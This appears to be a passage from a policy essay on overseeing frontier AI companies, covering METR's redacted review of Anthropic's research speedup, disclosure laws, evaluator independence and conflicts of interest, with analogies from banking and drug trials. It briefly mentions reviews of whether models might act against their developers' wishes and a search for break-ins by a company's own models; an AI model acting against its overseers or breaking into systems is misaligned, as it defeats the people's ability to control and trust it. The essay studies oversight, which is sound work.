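Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered.

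Anthropic redacted far more in the second case, though it had no more power to do so than in the first, probably because of the subject. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's risk report and discussed whether the company's models might act against their developers' wishes. The later study used internal data on how quickly the company was improving its models, and Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A contract that limits redaction to certain categories therefore offers little protection if the most important evidence falls within them.

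*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told METR with what it told the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

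The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, and such figures can trigger safety measures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report alone would have given readers less reason to suspect this, and they still can't see much of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

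Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

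### How bank examiners keep secrets

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners who work inside large banks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did when he promised the access in September. The comparison is helpful because American bank examiners have long had deep access under strict secrecy rules, but their powers are very different from METR's.

Government examiners can demand a bank's records, and a bank that dislikes the results cannot end the examinations. The examiners send their findings to the bank's board and expect directors to read them. The examination report, the bank's safety rating and related letters are "confidential supervisory information", which legally belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may share this information with directors and employees who need it, but may not publish it without permission, even to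 reassure worried customers.

Regulators give two main reasons for this secrecy. Bankers speak more openly to an examiner if they do not expect their answers to appear in a newspaper. And news of a poor rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money, which might cause the failure the examiner was trying to prevent.

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what evaluators may reveal about them, whereas in banking the regulator decides what a bank may reveal about its examination. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the banking comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Anthropic may be trying to address part of this problem. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

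Confidential information about banks can leak through personal contacts even when the law protects it. Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 2014, when he joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs and soon began advising a bank he used to examine. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents, and Bansal used some of them in his work for Goldman. In September 2014, a senior colleague at Goldman noticed that Bansal had circulated confidential supervisory information and reported it.

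Goldman fired Bansal and his supervisor. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property, and a judge sentenced both to probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. Both men knew the rules, so clearer instructions would probably have made no difference. Goldman discovered the leak because Bansal shared the documents widely enough for an honest colleague to see them. If he had only read them at home and given better advice, Goldman might never have noticed.

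Secrecy also hid a serious problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. In a review the following month, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors and investors could have used that information, although publishing it might only have made the bank collapse sooner. Most AI safety findings could not cause anything like a bank run, so an AI company that wants the same secrecy needs another reason, such as the risk of helping attackers.

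### What the law requires companies to reveal

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies, report certain incidents to the state, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials don't need an evaluator to get these summaries, but the developer writes them and chooses what to assess. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published safety policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it makes vague promises, which are also less useful to the public.

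The act's whistleblower rules come closest to giving directors a right to hear bad news. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish the employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

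Large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report.

If one of Lab A's engineers had reported the failed safeguard through such a channel, the directors would have been entitled to hear about it even if managers disagreed. But they might not have heard for three months, and a company may release a model within weeks. The rules also do not cover many people who might notice a problem, such as contractors and engineers with no responsibility for safety. They do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, an outside evaluator or a rival. The quarterly reports go to the developer's own officers and directors, which on a plain reading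 excludes Anthropic's trustees and members of the OpenAI Foundation's board who do not also sit on the company's board.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must disclose more detail, but mostly to officials. By signing, a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety policy and a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

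The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also agree to have the board or one of its committees oversee the most serious risks, and to make someone responsible for assuring these overseers that the company's safety processes work. The code mentions a head of internal audit as one possibility, which is close to what Schuett recommends.

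Under both systems, officials receive more information than the public does. This can prevent harm if they have the staff to understand it and the power to act on it. Otherwise, confidential reporting may only let a company say that it has informed the authorities.

### Is secrecy worth its cost?

The best reason to keep a safety finding secret is that it could help attackers. But that risk justifies secrecy only until the company fixes the problem, and usually only for the part of the finding that explains the attack method.

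Anthropic's argument that details of its research could speed up other developers is harder to assess. If rapid progress is dangerous, as Amodei has argued, helping every lab go faster would increase the danger. But withholding those details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. They also can't easily separate the harmless part from the rest, because the speed of Anthropic's research is both the safety finding and the commercial secret.

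Every additional person or organization that holds a secret is a possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that works for several labs is an attractive target, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

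Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. When a financial auditor says that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, readers can look up the rules, but an evaluator who says that a model is safe enough is offering a judgement that other researchers can't test or improve without seeing the evidence behind it.

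Cotra's argument is persuasive for most safety findings, particularly those about failures. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for the break-ins by its own models, and OpenAI did not have to publish a training method to prompt that search. A private warning to Anthropic might have had the same effect but would not have reached developers, researchers and officials whom OpenAI had not thought to warn.

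### What rivals tell each other

Companies can also share findings with each other without telling the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

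This lets companies warn a rival about a shared weakness before attackers learn of it. But an exchange between competitors is hard for outsiders to assess, because they can't see which warnings members send or hold back. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer had joined by 2024. A company's directors would presumably hear about a rival's warning only if their managers passed it on.

Antitrust law also limits what members can discuss. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A warning that a safeguard fails resembles that kind of information, but an agreement between two companies to postpone the next model until the safeguard works does not, even if both want to protect the public.

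In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so neither company had to reveal what it was working on. Each still got a critic with the expertise to find problems and little reason to be lenient.

A director with a partner at a rival could use such a channel without breaking her duty to her own company. If she thinks Lab B should know about the failed safeguard, she can ask Lab A's managers to send a warning through the Forum without revealing the training method. The managers may refuse because the warning would help a competitor, and she would then have to persuade the rest of the board.

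## Are outside evaluators and public advisers more independent?

Outside evaluators and public advisers have no duty to a company's shareholders, which ought to make them more independent than its directors. But evaluators depend on AI companies for access and sometimes for money, and many of the best qualified people in both groups have worked for the companies. Most rules for evaluators and advisers require them to disclose conflicts of interest, not eliminate them.

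### Who pays the evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. They write that evaluators are currently funded by both philanthropy and the companies. The paper has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce who would be subject to the rules it proposes. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for about six years.

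Evaluators differ in whether they accept money from AI companies. METR has said it takes no payment from them for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses in its public reports whether the company paid, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results.

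Apollo Research offers evaluations and a monitoring product called Watcher. If a company that Apollo evaluates also bought Watcher, Apollo could lose sales by publishing an unwelcome finding, even if its evaluation fee were fixed.

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can raise money from donors, but it still depends on a company for access to its unreleased models. Companies take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a company to deny them access to later models. Financial auditors also want to keep their clients, but the law requires many companies to be audited whether or not they like the results.

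Companies choose which private evaluators to give access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they have selected, but this overlooks government testers.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator that receives nothing from the company it tests may still depend on a grant from a donor who gains when that company does well.

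### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025 eight organizations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. That month the forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

AEF-1 covers evaluators' access, conflicts of interest and control over their own analysis, as well as what they report and how they protect sensitive information. It prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

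The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It asked companies to use only evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, and that have no other significant commercial business with one. Large sales of a product like Watcher to a company under evaluation would break the condition on commercial business.

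Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who dismisses warnings of human extinction from AI as "crank claims", thinks the standard is far too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps:

- AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor to control it.
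- The standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- No rule stops a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

He illustrates them with an invented family. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization funded by his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much stock as he gave up.

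The gaps also matter in less extreme cases. Nasdaq's test for directors covers the previous three years and includes in-laws, so it would catch some ties that, according to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 misses. The standard is less to blame for the problem he raises about future access, because evaluators cannot fix it by agreeing on rules among themselves. A government would have to require the access, or the companies would have to give up the right to withdraw it.

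*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traced careers and funding among the forum's members, which by then numbered twelve. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for Longview, a philanthropic adviser. These careers are on record, but Bak-Coleman's conclusion that the industry has captured the evaluators is an inference from them.

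Some of the links are between evaluators. In its letter, the forum asks companies to admit several evaluators so that the companies hear differing views. But evaluators that share advisers and donors may also miss the same problems, in which case four reports that agree would be weaker evidence than they seem.

METR also has old ties to OpenAI, which it now evaluates. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and METR began as a project inside the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. Christiano is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. His connection to METR may help it be heard when it finds a problem, but it could also make METR's staff reluctant to conclude that the committee had failed.

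### Who may own shares

Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier AI companies. Barring all of them from audits might leave too few qualified people, so the paper sets different rules for different roles. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company under audit and should disclose any indirect one, such as a fund that owns its shares. Others working on the audit may keep their shares but should disclose them.

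This advice is stricter than Nasdaq's rule for directors, who can own stock in the company and still count as independent. That makes sense because a director is supposed to care about the shareholders' returns and an auditor is not. But the ban covers only the company being audited. A lead auditor with a large holding in a rival would have a reason to be harsh and would see confidential information that could help the rival.

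One practical reason the paper gives for leniency is that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice. That reason became weaker for Anthropic in November 2026, when its shares began trading. The listing may also give indirect stakes to many people who never chose to invest in Anthropic, through index funds that buy its shares.

The same problem of scale affects limits on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator with four equally large clients would get 25% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven such clients to get below 15%. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could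 take other kinds of work.

The paper recommends a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, but does not say how long it should be. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent AI company employee could work on a narrow technical part of the audit under someone else's direction. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

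### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that companies could not train models on the answers. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

Epoch also updated its paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems had not known about the funding. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

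Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. It promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would have access.

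There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, which could explain the gap. Epoch showed that it was willing to embarrass a funder by publishing the lower score.

Even so, the secrecy did harm, because most people who read about the 25% score in December did not know that OpenAI had access to the answers and could not take it into account. The score could have been misleading even if Epoch's staff were entirely honest. Disclosure would have warned readers, but only problems that OpenAI had never seen could test whether the score was genuine. SecureBio now keeps a set of test questions that it shares with nobody outside the organization, and regularly checks whether models do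 worse on them than on its other questions.

AEF-1 appeared about a year after FrontierMath. An evaluator with a contract like Epoch's could not follow AEF-1's disclosure rule, so the rule gives evaluators a reason to refuse such terms when a company asks for them.

### The EU's panel

The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also file public declarations of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

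These rules are strong against ties to companies, including rivals of the company under discussion, but less clear about indirect money. A professor whose laboratory depends on a charity might count as independent of every AI provider, even if the charity's main donor owned a large stake in one. A published declaration would at least let others notice the grant.

The rules for private evaluators are less settled. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, at least when they can find qualified ones.

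### The UN's panel

The United Nations has a panel of 40 scientists and other experts that summarizes research on AI for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep disclosing them. No more than two members may share an affiliation. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion.

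The UN panel also does not exclude employees of AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that its members include Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Neither could sit on the EU's panel while holding those jobs.

The panel published its first report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each had given or on what conditions. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN body that had recommended creating the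 panel, and that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Two months later, the British news outlet Byline Times made the more serious accusation that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

At least one set of ties like this is public. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. Open Philanthropy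 did not become a shareholder in OpenAI through its earlier grant.

The payments are facts, but it is an inference that they make the panel less independent. That inference is a reasonable ground for asking for more disclosure, but a weak explanation of the panel's conclusions. Bengio has warned for years that the companies are building something dangerous, and their investors would have little financial reason to pay him to say so. If donors did influence the panel, they may have influenced its choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues complain that its report emphasized catastrophic risks over the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of its most prominent members. They do not doubt the members' integrity, and scientists often work on a risk because they already think it is important.

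The Byline Times headline says that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". This is less of a concession than it sounds, because the General Assembly had expected members to have conflicts and required only that they disclose them. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial. That is a fair argument for disclosing conflicts to the UN, but governments and the public cannot take into account conflicts they do not know about.

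### How the rules compare with those for directors

The table sets the main rules side by side.

| Who | Money and shares | Jobs | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of Nasdaq companies | Payments above $120,000 a year disqualify; owning shares does not | Three years must pass after working for the company | Binding on listed companies |
| Evaluators under AEF-1 | No payment that depends on results; financial dependence disclosed | Recent jobs and pending offers escape the check, according to Bak-Coleman | Voluntary |
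| Auditors under Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Lead auditors own no direct stake in the audited company; others disclose theirs | A waiting period of no fixed length, with exceptions | None yet |
| EU panel | Independence from every AI provider; public declarations | No current job at an AI provider | Binding |
| UN panel | Disclosure to the UN | Company employees may serve | Binding, but only on disclosure |

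A director who puts another interest before the company's can face a lawsuit for disloyalty. An evaluator who does the same may have broken a contract with the company, but the public usually cannot sue over a lenient report. The main penalty is damage to the evaluator's reputation if someone finds out.

American government testers face a tougher rule than any in the table. A federal criminal law generally bars officials from taking part in matters that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. The law also covers the financial interests of any organization with which the official is negotiating a job, so a government tester in Andy's position would have to step aside or turn down Ann's offer. It does not cover ordinary friendships, although separate ethics rules may.

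### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. If everyone with a former employer, a shareholding or a close friend in the industry had to leave, some evaluation organizations might have to close. There is some support for this worry from the drug committees, where tighter limits on conflicts of interest lowered members' average expertise.

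The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a stricter design for the UN panel. A main committee of scientists and other experts with no direct ties to industry or government would lead the panel, and a committee member would chair each of four working groups. The panel could then consult industry experts about how companies work without letting them control its conclusions.

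A shortage of experts is a better argument against banning people with conflicts of interest than against requiring disclosure. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats, and publishing the members' interests would have excluded only those unwilling to reveal them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, although the UN's climate panel keeps its members' forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

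Shares are also easier to deal with than other ties, because an expert can sell them without losing any knowledge. Friendships and past jobs can't be removed this way, and a recent employee may be the only person available who understands how a company trains its models. Under Brundage and colleagues' rules, a researcher who left Lab A last year could explain why its safeguard failed, while a lead auditor with no shares in Lab A signed the report. The lead auditor would still have to know enough to notice if the explanation was too favorable to the lab.

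## Which safeguards reduce conflicts and leaks?

An overseer with a conflict of interest can disclose it, stay out of some decisions or sell the shares that cause it. Experiments suggest that disclosure helps mainly when people can still avoid the conflict. A company can withhold papers from overseers, limit how long they serve and where they work next, or refuse to appoint people with certain ties. The best evidence on bans on such ties comes from Italian banks, and the closest working model of an information barrier comes from the committees that monitor drug trials.

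### Disclosure can make advice worse

In theory, people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest should discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with 147 students and jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

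| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice about $4 higher. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50. Their average estimate was almost exactly right because high and low guesses cancelled out, but individual guesses were further off.

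Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

One weakness of the experiment is that students generally guessed too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. In a follow-up, 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

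These advisers could not avoid their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the result with a dot-counting task, then let advisers turn down the arrangement that created the conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average advice was about 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 without it, and the share of recipients who gave a correct answer was 35% with disclosure and 14% without. A third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, also found that fewer accepted a conflict they would have to disclose.

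A disclosure rule may persuade a prospective director to sell shares before joining a board, but it is much less likely to remove a conflict that comes from the director's marriage.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or when the people they advise can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection fits boardrooms, where biased directors usually believe their own arguments and nobody learns the right answer right away. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers care about their reputations.

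These experiments were all short and involved small sums of money, whereas directors work together for years and may learn how far to trust one another. But familiarity can also make a disclosure harder to act on. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, because rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could reject it privately. A board could get the same benefit by discussing a director's advice after the director has left the room.

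### Recusal works only if it starts early

Recusal from a vote does little if the director has already read the papers or passed them on. Michael Franklin recused himself at Whole Earth Brands after he had allegedly leaked a valuation, and the company later sent him papers about the sale anyway.

Deciding what a recusal covers is also difficult at an AI company. A director with an interest in an energy supplier can skip the occasional decision about energy, but a director with an interest in a rival lab has a stake in almost every decision about a new model. A safety director who stayed out of all those decisions would have very little left to do, and Christiano's recusal from model evaluations at CAISI already comes close to this.

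### How drug trials keep results from the company

In many drug trials, patients receive either the new drug or a placebo, and the people running the trial should not know which group is doing better, because they might change how they run it. But someone has to check that the drug is not killing people. Many companies therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who see results that the company and the public do not.

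FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft of new guidance for companies, describes how the committee should work:

1. A statistician who has no part in running the trial compares the two groups.
2. The committee meets the company in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data.
3. The company's staff leave, and the statistician shows the committee the comparison.
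4. The committee recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial.

If a trial should continue, the data monitoring committee's report to the company may be a single sentence. If the trial should change, the committee gives the company only the data it needs to decide. The committee usually needs less proof to recommend stopping a trial for harm than for benefit. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that the FDA's draft guidance is not yet in effect. The agency's 2006 guidance remains in place until the draft is finalized.

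Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the company, apart from their fee for serving, or with its direct competitors. The charter should also explain how the committee will identify and consider members' service on committees for competing products. An earlier notice, FDA (2005), recommended that companies exclude people with serious conflicts and disclose lesser ones to the rest of the committee. Unlike Nasdaq's test for independent directors, these rules treat a tie to a competitor as a problem in itself.

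The FDA also advises against appointing members with strong views about the treatment, because they may not judge the data objectively. An AI company that applied this rule too broadly would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about AI risk. It would make more sense to exclude someone who has publicly declared a particular model safe or unsafe before seeing the test results.

Strict rules are hardest to follow where experts are scarce. Goodwin's *Understanding Data Monitoring Committee Conflict of Interest Limitations* (2023) points out that for a rare disease, there may be as few informed experts as patients. Frontier AI has a similar shortage of experts.

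### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when a company breaks the barrier. The FDA wanted to know whether Contrave, Orexigen's weight-loss drug, increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial enrolled 8,910 people, and the FDA let Orexigen apply for approval using a confidential early analysis while the trial continued.

That analysis was done after a quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and the results looked excellent for Contrave. According to *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* (2024), 59 patients on placebo had suffered an event, compared with 35 on Contrave. NEJM (2015) reported that Orexigen shared the results with more than 100 people inside and outside the company. When the FDA found out, it demanded a second trial.

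In March 2015 the results became public because Orexigen had used them in a patent application. Its shares rose 32% on the news, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). The trial's lead investigator, Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, said the release was "strictly forbidden".

By the time half of the planned events had occurred, there were 102 on the placebo and 90 on Contrave. Of these, 43 on the placebo and 55 on Contrave had occurred since the first analysis, so most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reported that the shares then fell 14%.

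The trial ended early on the advice of its steering committee. Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety Of Anti-Obesity Drug Is Inconclusive* (2016) explains that the results ruled out a doubling of cardiovascular risk but not an increase of more than 40%, the threshold the trial was designed to test. A new trial would take another three to four years. AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* quotes an editorial warning that repeated breaches could force the FDA to require full safety studies before approving a drug.

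The numbers Orexigen released were accurate but incomplete. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by releasing favorable early tests of a model while the rest were still confidential. Nothing suggests that the monitoring committee leaked the results. The company had received them for a legitimate purpose and then passed them on, so rules that bind only the overseers would not have helped.

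AI companies could copy these committees only in part. In a drug trial, the overseers know more than the managers, whereas at an AI company the managers usually hear about a safety finding first. Outside testers could report to the safety committee first, but engineers can't fix a failed safeguard if it is hidden from them.

### Selling shares, waiting periods and fixed terms

Selling shares is the best response to a conflict that comes only from owning stock. A rule requiring the sale also needs to cover a partner's shares, or the household could keep the same stake in the partner's name.

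A waiting period before an overseer may join a rival gives secrets time to go out of date. It also makes the overseer less likely to favor a possible employer. The right length depends on the secret, since a launch date may be worthless within months and a training method may stay valuable for longer. A waiting period has limited effect if the overseer can still talk to friends at the rival. It may also be hard to enforce in California, where courts refuse to uphold most noncompete agreements. A company could instead withhold part of an overseer's pay until the period ends, but a determined rival might cover the loss.

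Fixed terms limit the time an overseer has to grow close to managers, but they can also strengthen a chief executive who helps choose replacements. Coles and colleagues found weaker oversight where more directors had joined under the current chief executive, and frequent turnover would increase that share. This is less of a problem if a trust or nonprofit parent finds the candidates independently. Renewable terms create another conflict, since a member who wants to stay has to please whoever decides on renewal. A single long, nonrenewable term avoids this conflict, but it forces out members who have learned the job. Each departure also adds another former overseer who knows the company's secrets.

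### Italy's ban on shared bank directors

Bans are easier to enforce than rules about what people may say. *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) studies the effects of Italy's sudden ban on banks sharing directors.

In December 2011, with Italy close to default, a new government issued an emergency decree to restore confidence. One article barred people from holding senior positions at two competing banking groups and gave those who did until the end of April 2012 to choose between them. An earlier version of the study, Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2024), reports that 125 of Italy's 604 banks were linked in this way just before the ban. The linked banks' combined weight in local lending fell by about 95% after the ban. Banks had not expected it, so they had not already rearranged their boards to suit their pricing.

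Many Italian businesses borrow from several banks at once, so Barone and colleagues could compare the interest rates that different banks charged the same business in the same quarter. They counted a loan as affected if the lender shared directors with other banks in the province and the linked banks together made at least 20% of the loans there. Because a bank could meet this test in one province but not in another, they could also compare loans made by the same bank. Trouble at a particular business or bank therefore could not explain the result.

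After the ban, rates on the affected loans fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points relative to other loans, which saves about €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The fall took about a year to become clear and reached 0.29 points after three years. It was larger where the linked banks had a bigger share of the market. Rates also began to vary more between loans, as expected when banks stop coordinating. The banks did not lend less, which counts against the idea that shared directors had helped borrowers by spreading useful information.

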